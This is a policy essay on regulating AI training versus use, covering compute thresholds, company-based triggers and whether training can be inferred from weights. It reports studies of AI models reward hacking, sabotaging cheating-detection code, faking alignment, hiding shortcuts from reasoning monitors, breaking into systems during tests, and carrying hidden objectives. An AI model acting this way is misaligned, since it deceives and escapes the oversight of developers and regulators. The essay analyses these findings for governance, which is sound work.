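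Testing earlier doesn't solve the problem either. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably do so during training, and that developers will find them hardest to assess then. Developers' own audits are not a dependable substitute. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as it found in the four break-ins. Redwood Research argues that neither capability tests nor exercises in which auditors look for deliberately planted faults give strong reason to trust such audits.

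### Faults that begin in training

A regulator that distrusts tests might prefer to control the causes of bad behaviour, if anyone can identify them. Two findings link specific training mistakes to specific faults in models.

In the first, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat at programming tasks, in some versions by adding synthetic documents to its training. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were open to cheating. One trick was to make a program exit early so that the automatic check recorded a success. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage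 the code in 12% of cases. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning showed it pretending to be aligned.

Ordinary safety training afterwards made the model behave well in chat-style conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, where it acted on its own over many steps. This result supports the case for training rules most strongly, because a regulator who tested only conversations would have passed the model.

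In the same study, the researchers cut the broader misalignment by 75–90% by changing one line of the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, so a law that banned developers from rewarding cheating would have prohibited this remedy. Developers also couldn't fully obey such a law, because they don't know all the ways to cheat at their own tasks. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, says Anthropic again reported in August 2026 that models which learn to cheat in training go on to develop more serious misalignment. The basic finding therefore doesn't rest on one experiment, though how to prevent the misalignment is less settled.

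The other finding comes from the Google run described earlier, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning and the share of unmentioned reward hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to the passage Cheng quotes, the use of words associated with hacking fell by 61% over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%. The model was therefore discussing shortcuts less and, as far as Google could tell, taking more of them. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, such discussion stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

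This evidence is limited to one small run, which Google analysed after the fact, and one comparison. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. It is also unclear how much a ban on such penalties would preserve. Google says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, but Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* concludes from the model's safety report that Argon can often defeat that monitoring anyway when motivated to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. Google does use the monitors' findings to make its systems harder to exploit. Mowshowitz thinks practices like this have not weakened monitoring much so far, and that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, perhaps including indirect pressure on the reasoning.

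### Which training rules could a legislature write?

The table lists the main candidates. A requirement to keep records or report needs less scientific support than a requirement to train in a particular way, because it does less harm if the science turns out to be wrong.

| Possible rule | Evidence behind it | Firm enough for law? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights from the first capable snapshot, and isolate models under test | Break-ins during tests in 2026; the weights are worth stealing before release | Yes |
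| Record which parts of training a model ran and what people reviewed | METR's estimate for Anthropic; Google found no significant acceleration | Yes for records, no for a fixed limit |
| Test snapshots during training and before internal use | Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared after its first review | Yes as a duty to test, no as proof of safety |
| Disclose training on scenarios that resemble safety tests | The dispute over why newer models did better than Mythos 5 | Yes for disclosure to evaluators |
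| Filter hazardous biology from the data of open-weight models | *Deep Ignorance*, on small models | Nearly; attacking the finished weights may serve as well |
| Do not reward cheating | Anthropic's coding experiments | No as a ban, yes for records of known cheating and the response |
| Do not reward or penalise written reasoning | One small Google run and a comparison | Yes for disclosure; a ban is arguable |
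| Avoid large jumps in capability between generations | Argument, with no experiment behind it | No |

The security rule is the easiest to defend because it doesn't depend on any theory of how models acquire their goals, and because no test of a finished model can show that nobody copied it six months earlier.

Among the rules on training methods, the rule against scoring a model's written reasoning is the strongest candidate for a ban. The evidence for it is thin, but the rule is narrow, developers can check their own records for the most direct breaches, and Google and Anthropic already try to follow it. But scoring only the final answers can still affect the reasoning indirectly, and a ban that ignored this might falsely reassure people. Requiring developers to disclose any direct scoring, and to measure how often their models take shortcuts without mentioning them in their reasoning,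 would produce the evidence needed to decide whether to adopt a ban.

A rule against large jumps in capability is much weaker, because nobody has settled how to measure a jump. Limiting training compute instead would also raise questions about what to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the computing that generates synthetic data, or the runs that fail and restart. CFG would go further and have governments define some systems as too risky to develop. That requires predicting what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it, which is difficult if Anderljung and colleagues are right that dangerous abilities arrive unexpectedly.

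One reply is that developers can adopt good practice without being told to, and they often do. Google published its finding about written reasoning and urged the industry to keep reasoning transparent. Anthropic's one-line remedy came from its own research, and a law that had fixed the approved method a year earlier might have discouraged the experiment. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. They promised stronger internal controls and monitoring, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. OpenAI has since said it will allow some form of embedded outside evaluators, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*.

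The results are uneven, however. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured how often finished models cheated across 25 test scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's policy on written reasoning evidently did not keep Flash from cheating. Yet Gray Swan measured these differences without seeing any training records, so a government worried about cheating could set a maximum rate for finished models and let developers decide how to meet it. The doubts about tests that models recognise would apply to this limit too.

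Voluntary practice is least convincing where outsiders can't see the result and the company may not notice a failure. Anthropic had already chosen to keep its reward code away from its models' reasoning, and the error still affected three models. A legal duty alone would not have prevented that mistake, but a requirement to check the reward data during training, and to let an auditor repeat the check, might well have caught it sooner.

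## Why do critics want to regulate use instead?

Critics of training rules mostly accept that AI can do harm, but they want the law to target people who use it harmfully and leave developers free to build models as they choose. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) makes this case on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in technology companies and would benefit if model developers had fewer duties. In 2024, Politico listed the firm among those lobbying Washington against strict safety rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #64*). An early 2026 essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* also urged governments to regulate AI use rather than the underlying models.

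### Context and existing law

The same model can help a charity write fundraising letters and help a criminal write fraudulent ones, and its training records are the same in both cases. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that regulators who certify a model in advance would have to foresee every task, tool and setting it might meet, including tools that don't exist yet. It proposes evaluating AI systems continuously while they are in use, much as governments regulate driving or medicine. The article criticizes testing before release, so its argument counts against some deployment rules as well as training rules.

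Some dangers depend much less on context, though. Poorly secured weights are a risk no matter who the developer's customers are. A use rule also works poorly when the fault lies in the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users have little ability to detect deceptive tendencies that a model acquired in training, and may be harmed by them. Telling customers to use a model responsibly does not protect them if the model defrauds them.

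Perault also argues that existing law already covers most misuse. Governments punish people who commit crimes with computers, though no single law governs how computers are built, and they punish assault with a hammer without regulating how hammers are made. Laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade practices have no exception for AI. He accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need to share information better. His argument is persuasive for ordinary crimes. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want special rules for frontier developers, agree that identity fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material are already illegal.

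Some technologies are regulated more strictly than hammers, however. American regulators license and continually inspect nuclear plants, and they approve drugs one product at a time, because punishing somebody after a disaster would be too late. Punishment also doesn't deter everyone. Gomes (2026) observes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that liability gives companies a reason to be careful but doesn't address non-commercial misuse. And when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no customer was using them, so a law against misuse by customers would not have applied.

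### What regulators don't know

Officials may not know which training methods are safe, and could write bad ones into law. Bronwyn Howell, interviewed in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating AI*, doubts that guardrails based on past technologies will work for systems that people do not yet understand well. Toner and Fist, who favoured some regulation, had a similar worry in 2023. They wrote that frontier developers had no mature best practices for managing risk and that government agencies had little expertise. They also thought it was too early to require particular capability tests, because nobody had agreed which ones to run.

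A ban on rewarding cheating would have outlawed the one-line remedy in Anthropic's cheating experiments, which supports the critics here. But the critics' objection applies to laws that prescribe methods, and much less to reporting duties, which help a regulator learn which methods work. Toner and Fist thought better government visibility was a feasible place to start.

Rules on use can preserve mistakes too. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that any rule about the best way to use AI builds in today's assumptions about how businesses and society work, and so may forbid useful things nobody has thought of yet.

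Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that the debate treats AI as a single object instead of a set of layers, which lets almost any risk justify sweeping oversight. It is fair to ask for more precision, and some training rules can provide it. A duty to secure a model's weights, for example, addresses theft at a known stage of development. A general licence to train is much harder to justify, because its supporters would have to say which risk it reduces and why a narrower rule would not do.

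### Startups and open models

Training rules may also burden small developers more than large ones. Perault argues that a big company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while a startup cannot. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), makes a similar argument about liability. He expects that if the law holds the creators of general-purpose tools responsible for what others do with them, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will create such tools.

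The usual reply is that frontier rules do not affect startups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Mowshowitz argues in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* that safety tests and disclosures add little to the cost of a training run that already costs over $100 million. He concedes that the tests could in theory come to cost tens of millions of dollars.

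Dean Ball, who later wrote the paper with Ramakrishnan, answered Mowshowitz on this point in early 2024, in an argument about California's SB 1047. Mowshowitz had named the French developer Mistral alongside Meta as a company that might one day have to worry about the bill. Ball replied in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that Mistral was less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees. A fixed threshold also catches more developers as computing gets cheaper, so startups stay exempt only if legislators keep raising it. California's legislators later added a minimum training cost of $100 million to SB 1047 to limit how many more developers the bill would catch this way.

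Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because they cannot monitor their users or correct a model after release. Gomes argues that restricting open models may push people towards providers and tools that nobody oversees. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from people evading other controls. US prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips, and in a 2025 survey 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither figure measures how many people would evade a limit on open weights.

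Gomes also points out that closed models share part of the problem. Researchers compromised the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can monitor or withdraw that service.

### Why lawmakers chose compute thresholds

The exemption for small developers depends on compute thresholds. Toner and Fist gave two main reasons for using them, besides ease of measurement. Training compute correlated strongly with capability for a given type of model, and the largest runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, more than small developers could afford. Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called training compute "an imperfect but robust proxy" for capability in his *Ninety-five theses on AI*.

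Critics often call compute thresholds arbitrary. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no research showed that models trained with 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. In a comment quoted in *AI #64*, Helen Toner accepted that 10^26 made no sense as a cutoff for extremely risky models. But she thought it made fairly good sense as a way to find models beyond the current cutting edge, which deserve scrutiny because nobody yet knows what they can do. A threshold with that purpose has to rise as the frontier moves.

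*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for training thresholds to work. Training advanced models must require large clusters of chips that authorities can monitor, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Distributed training, which spreads a run over many smaller clusters, threatens the first condition even if the total computing stays the same. The second fails if developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of training.

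### How the link to capability weakened

When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, pre-training used roughly 99% of a model's training compute. That changed with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering and did much better than other frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 observers estimated post-training at 10–20% of the total and expected the share to grow. Operations used for reinforcement learning still count towards a threshold, but they may add far more capability than the same number used for pre-training, so two models with equal totals can differ greatly in capability.

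Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and ability. A small model trained on a large one's outputs acquires much of the large model's ability with far less training of its own. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists such reuse among four techniques that could let developers avoid the duties attached to a threshold. The others are heavily fine-tuning an existing model, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of computing power when the model runs.

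*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute needed for pre-training. Gomes sees a gap in the EU's guidelines, because someone who removes a model's safeguards would normally use far too little compute to count as its developer.

Inference compute is the computing a model uses each time it runs. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts at a problem and choosing the best. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that reasoning models improved on three benchmarks of science and mathematics questions by an amount equivalent to using ten times more training compute.

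Suppose, then, that a developer trained an older model without such reasoning, using 2 × 10^26 operations. That is twice California's threshold. Another developer trains a reasoning model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. If the tenfold gain applies, the newer model performs like an older one trained with

2 × 10^25 × 10 = 2 × 10^26 operations.

The two models now perform equally well on these tests, but only the older one exceeds 10^26. The newer one still exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which heavy inference lets a model match another that had a hundred times more training. With a gain that large, a model could fall below both thresholds.

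| Hypothetical model | Training operations | Assumed gain | Performs like an older model trained with | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 × 10^26 | None | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning model | 2 × 10^25 | 10 times | 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Small model with very heavy inference | 2 × 10^24 | 100 times | 2 × 10^26 | No | No |

The tenfold gain comes from questions with easily checked answers, and it may be smaller for other kinds of work. The hundredfold gain is Ansari's illustration, not a measurement. Large developers can also apply the same techniques to their largest models, so the very best models will probably still exceed today's thresholds, and the models that thresholds miss are those slightly behind.

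Mowshowitz defended compute thresholds in May 2024, saying that their errors are false positives, which occur when somebody has used a lot of computing badly. Four months later OpenAI released o1-mini, a small version of o1 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was likely a false negative, since Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Still, Mowshowitz had challenged critics to name a lighter or more accurate test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better proxy among the properties of models.

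### Computing at the time of use

A legislature could try to count inference as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If training and inference have equal weight, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times the inference to get the same score. If inference has half the weight of training, it needs a hundred times as much. A statute would have to set those weights, and the right ones would probably differ between tasks.

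A compute threshold that included inference would also need a rule for whose inference counts. A developer can report a model's training compute once, but customers choose how long to run the model and how many copies to run together. The same weights could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

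Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect on regulation depends on how developers use the extra inference. If they mostly use it to answer customers' queries, training thresholds may lose much of their value, but open or stolen weights also become somewhat less important. If they use it in training, the consequences are less clear.

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules when a model runs, and found that major providers already used the basic technology for 15 of them commercially. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, and users who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in controls. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes more on privacy than monitoring training runs. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add rules at the time of use. The case for looking at use therefore gets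 stronger as training thresholds become less effective, but the resulting regulation would not necessarily be lighter, as critics might want.

### Who has to comply?

One of Hammond's theses, published in May 2024, was that regulating AI by use or risk often produces much broader laws than regulating the technology. Mowshowitz agreed strongly. He argued that to regulate use, a government has to check what everybody does with AI, which requires a lot of paperwork and eventually something like universal surveillance. The lab can handle a rule about the model on its own, he said, which leaves everyone else free.

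Ball called this a serious misunderstanding in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, because it ignored the option of regulating conduct. Fraud, for example, is illegal whatever tools the fraudster uses, so a law against it doesn't need to list AI applications. He agreed that the European approach was too broad. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Yet people may lawfully guess a colleague's mood by looking at them, and OpenAI had just demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could guess a person's mood through a phone camera.

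Hammond replied in the comments that the example supported his position. He thought conduct rules were better than use rules, but still broader than a threshold that subjects only a few laboratories to oversight. Ball objected that requiring government approval above a threshold could create a central planning agency, and he called 10^26 a made-up number. But they were closer than their opening exchange suggested, since in that Hyperdimensional discussion Ball accepted reporting requirements as a temporary measure and Hammond said he did not want formal approval either.

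Texas's HB 1709, which lawmakers actively considered until March 2025, later gave Mowshowitz's side a good example. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for decisions affecting people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill exempted small businesses from the requirements on users. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, as written, it might have required an assessment from an employer that merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

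Courts might have read HB 1709 more sensibly. During the SB 1047 dispute, Mowshowitz complained that critics assume officials will enforce every law to the letter, and Ball replied that relying on discretion only raises the question of who exercises it. But even on a generous reading, HB 1709 would have put duties on far more organisations than any frontier law. Ball's preferred conduct rules avoid most of that paperwork, but they generally apply after somebody has broken the law, which is too late to prevent the theft of a model or a dangerous internal test.

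### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare their approach with finance, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can approve individual products because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory.

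Regulating companies instead of individual models avoids some awkward definitions. A law that requires a report on each new model has to say when an updated or fine-tuned model counts as new. A company-based law could instead require regular reports on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models the company is training, storing or running. It would also cover small distilled models made by a large developer, as well as the developer's security and staff vetting.

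The trigger only determines who has duties. Legislators would still have to decide whether those duties concern training, deployment or both, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say the two of them may disagree about the details. The options they mention range from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear plants. California's SB 53 already partly uses such a trigger, since it reserves its heavier duties for developers with large revenues.

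Companies might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. They are probably right about American companies with accounts that officials can inspect.

A more serious weakness is that spending is also a proxy, and it misses cheap but capable models. Gomes cites R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and claimed could rival leading systems at a fraction of the cost. If models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, a law covering only the biggest spenders would miss many of their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on using or possessing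 such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination, so they favour heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack.

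## Can anyone tell from the finished weights how a model was trained?

A government that wants to enforce a training rule on a foreign developer may have little to go on except the finished weights. The regulator then has to infer the training process from them, and more than one process could have produced the same weights.

### Many histories, one model

Training can be treated as a function:

w = T(D, C, S, R)

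Here w is the finished weights, D is the data in the order the model sees it, C is the code, S is the settings, and R is the random choices, including the starting weights. Anyone who has D, C, S and R can in theory repeat the training and get w, apart from small numerical differences between chips.

Fitting a straight line is a very small example of training. The usual method, least squares, chooses the intercept and slope that make the squared errors as small as possible, and those two numbers are the line's "weights". Three datasets with no point in common can produce the same line:

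| Training data (x, y) | Fitted line |
|---|---|
| (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 5) | y = 1 + 2x |
| (0, 0), (1, 5), (2, 4) | y = 1 + 2x |
| (10, 21), (20, 41) | y = 1 + 2x |

Someone who knows only the intercept and slope can't tell which dataset produced them or whether it included the point (0, 0), but they can rule some datasets out. For example, least squares on the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives y = x, which is not this line, so those two points were not the whole dataset. Someone with only the finished numbers can therefore disprove a complete account of the training but can't confirm one.

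A large model keeps much more of its history than a line does. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, point out that a regression's coefficients are just summary statistics, while billions of weights have the capacity to retain details of individual records. For two possible histories, h1 and h2, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(w | h1) / P(w | h2),

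which is how much more probable these weights are under one history than under the other. If the ratio is 1, no test of the weights can separate the two histories. If it is far from 1 but nobody can calculate it, the obstacle is practical, and better methods might remove it.

Some facts that matter to legislators, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or whether someone stole a snapshot of the model, are not inputs to the training process, so the finished weights provide no evidence about them.

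### Why nobody can show that data was left out

Under European privacy law, a person may ask a company to erase their data, and the company may then have to show that its model no longer depends on the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

Neural networks usually learn in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights (its gradient), and applies the average:

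new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient of the batch

A batch of training examples affects a model's weights only through the average of the examples' gradients. Suppose a model had one weight and a batch held two examples with gradients of 2 and 6. The average is 4, so a different batch with gradients of 3 and 5 would produce the same step. A developer could replace the first batch with the second in its log, and anyone rerunning the logged training would still get the same weights at every later step. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

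Forging is harder in a real model because the averages have to agree across all the weights at once. But averages of large batches drawn from the same source tend to be close together, and Thudi and colleagues prove that the chance of finding a good substitute approaches certainty as batches grow. They also tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, taking training steps that had used a particular example and searching for batches without it that had nearly the same effect. With batches of 1,000 examples, the remaining error was about 10^-6. When they drew substitutes from only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 10^-4.

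A developer could therefore leave a model untouched and produce a plausible log that omits the disputed data, so logs written after training have the same problem as weights. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) addresses this by having the company prove cryptographically that it carried out the right procedure. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) relies on records made during training.

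The experiment forged individual training steps in a tiny model, within a tolerance, and according to the paper a stricter check might catch the method. The theorem also assumes that the substitute data comes from the same source as the original, so it gives no reason to think that training on poetry could produce the weights of a model trained on virology. A claim to have left out a whole subject is easier to test than a claim to have left out one document, which is close to untestable. If a model readily answers detailed questions about a pathogen, its developer probably did not filter that material well. If it resists attempts to teach it the subject, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did, that is some evidence of filtering.

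### Was this document in the training data?

Membership inference tests are meant to detect whether a model was trained on a particular document. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training on a document usually raises the probabilities of the tokens in it. The simplest test averages the logarithms of those probabilities and flags the document if the average is high. Anyone with the weights can calculate the probabilities, though a hosted service may not reveal them.

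Researchers often score these tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training document above a random unused one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

Some early scores were high because the comparison was unfair. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training documents and articles from after the start of 2023 as the unused ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple word-counting program that caught 94.7% of the training documents on this benchmark while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The program had no access to the model and had instead learned to tell old articles from new ones.

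Wang and colleagues avoided this by taking a model saved partway through training and comparing documents it had already been trained on with documents due later in the same shuffled order. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, six published tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

A predictable document gets high probabilities whether or not the model trained on it. Stronger tests correct for this by training reference models, some with the document and some without it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models and used 128 references in each main test. No regulator is going to train 128 copies of a frontier model, and even with that many references, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.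 For the largest model, with about a billion weights, it was 0.553. The AUC for a small model rose from 0.62 to 0.744 when the model saw half as much data twice. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reported in 2026 that the same kind of test becomes much less precise when developers take ordinary steps against overfitting.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran probably the cleanest experiment so far. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer had published the data and its order. They matched 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair at random. The developer's own run was identical apart from the insertions, so it was an almost perfect reference. Even so, for documents inserted once, a test that wrongly flagged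 1% of unused documents caught only 3.8% of the used ones.

Suppose an inspector checks 100,000 documents, of which the developer used 200. At those rates, the test would correctly flag about eight documents and wrongly flag about 998, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

Groups of documents are much easier to detect than single documents, because small effects add up. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that training had used a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was a second official run on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the model as it stood before this stage of training. Repetition again made a large difference. The test detected 79% of papers inserted eight times, with a 1% rate of false alarms, though this sample had only about 100 pairs. After post-training,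 89% of the average effect remained.

These results depend on having similar documents that the developer is known not to have used. Scientific papers that the model had never seen also became more probable because it had trained on similar papers, and this shift was nearly twice the effect of training on a paper directly. Without the unused documents for comparison, an inspector could mistake the shift for proof that the model had trained on a particular paper. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already warned in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag data that only resembles the training data, and that an accused company could use this to discredit the tests in court.

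### Proving that a developer used particular data

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that even much better tests for whether a model was trained on particular data would not settle a real dispute. To be convincing, an accuser has to show how rarely the test gives a false positive. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the disputed data, but outsiders do not know the rest of the training set and could not afford to retrain the model if they did.

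Their example is a developer that removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model still learns about Harry Potter from reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages. It will assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version in which the hero is called Leo Osborne, although it never trained on either.

Banaei and colleagues controlled the training run themselves, so their results do not refute this argument. But the results suggest that the argument is weaker when a developer discloses its data and training recipe, because others can then build a good reference model. A disclosure rule could therefore make the weights more useful as evidence.

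Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of proof. A data owner can hide a random string, called a canary, in a document before publishing it. The owner then ranks all the strings that could have been chosen by how probable the model finds them. If there were N possible strings and the developer did not train on the document, the chance that the real one ranks in the top k is at most k/N. For example, a random nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so its chance of ranking in the top 1,000 is at most one in a million. The owner can also watermark the text with a statistical pattern of word choices, which a test can detect even if only 5% of the training text carries it.

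Canaries and watermarks have to be in place before the developer collects the data. A canary that the model trains on only once may leave a trace too weak to detect, and data cleaning may remove the canary.

The remaining kind of proof is memorised text, which needs no preparation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a probability of at least 0.1% as extraction. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time, since 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005.

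Researchers tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, and the researchers got a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter book by prompting the model with the first few words of chapter one.

A developer would find it hard to explain that away as coincidence. But all 200 books came from a collection that several models are known to have been trained on, so a failure to extract a book is poor evidence that the developer did not use it. Extraction also doesn't show where the developer got the text. The developer may have bought the book, taken a pirated copy or collected long quotations from many websites, and a law on data acquisition might treat these very differently.

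### Does one model descend from another?

Regulators sometimes need to know whether one model was built from another, for example to apply a FRONTIER Act emergency order to a suspended model's successors.

Tests for shared weights are much more reliable than membership tests. Separate training runs start from unrelated random numbers, while fine-tuning starts from an existing model and usually leaves much of it intact. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the units inside a network can be reordered without changing what the network does. If two models are unrelated, the actual order of one should match the other no better than a random order would. For example, unrelated models would have a one in 1,000 chance of matching better in the actual order than in all of 999 random orders.

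The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models and found all 69 related pairs. The test worked even for a model fine-tuned on 750 billion tokens. A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed another that realigns them first. The second test is harder to evade but does not give an exact error rate.

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) remove the structure that independently trained networks have in common and compare what remains. Their method separated related from unrelated models perfectly on two small benchmarks, including a set of language models with about 30 million weights. The method can show that two models have a common ancestor, but not which came first.

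Some methods only require querying a model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* compares two models' answers to random prompts. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* adds a guaranteed limit on false attributions and tests its method on 455 models with up to 3 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have.

Distilling a model means training a new one on its outputs without copying its weights, so Zhu et al. and Thakur and Khoury both count the two models as unrelated. Tests like theirs could therefore help apply an emergency order to models built on the suspended model's weights, but not to models distilled from it.

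In a South Korean dispute in January 2026, Upstage used its training records to answer a suspicion raised by its model's weights. Models in a programme for independent foundation models had to be developed from scratch, and the head of another AI startup alleged that Upstage's entry, Solar Open 100B, was derived from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he pointed to a 96.8% similarity in certain parameters. Such a figure means little until somebody measures how similar the same parameters are in unrelated models. Upstage held a public session the next day and disclosed the model's entire training record. It also said, as Digital Today reported, that it had taken some of its published code from an open-source library under a licence that allowed this.

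### Hidden objectives and unexplained traits

A regulator might care less about which model a system was derived from than about whether training gave it a harmful objective. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find such an objective. The researchers trained a model to exploit known quirks in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

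The successful teams could search the training data, so the study does not show that the weights alone would have been enough. The auditors also knew that the model had been deliberately altered, whereas a regulator would usually not know whether there was anything to find.

Other methods depend on an earlier version of the model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites a 2026 technique for detecting planted behaviour that relies on the original base model's weights and works less well without them. Theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test could detect certain alterations to certain kinds of model.

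Auditors who find an unwanted trait may still be unable to trace it to the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the filtered numbers. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies could pass through seemingly innocent data in the same way.

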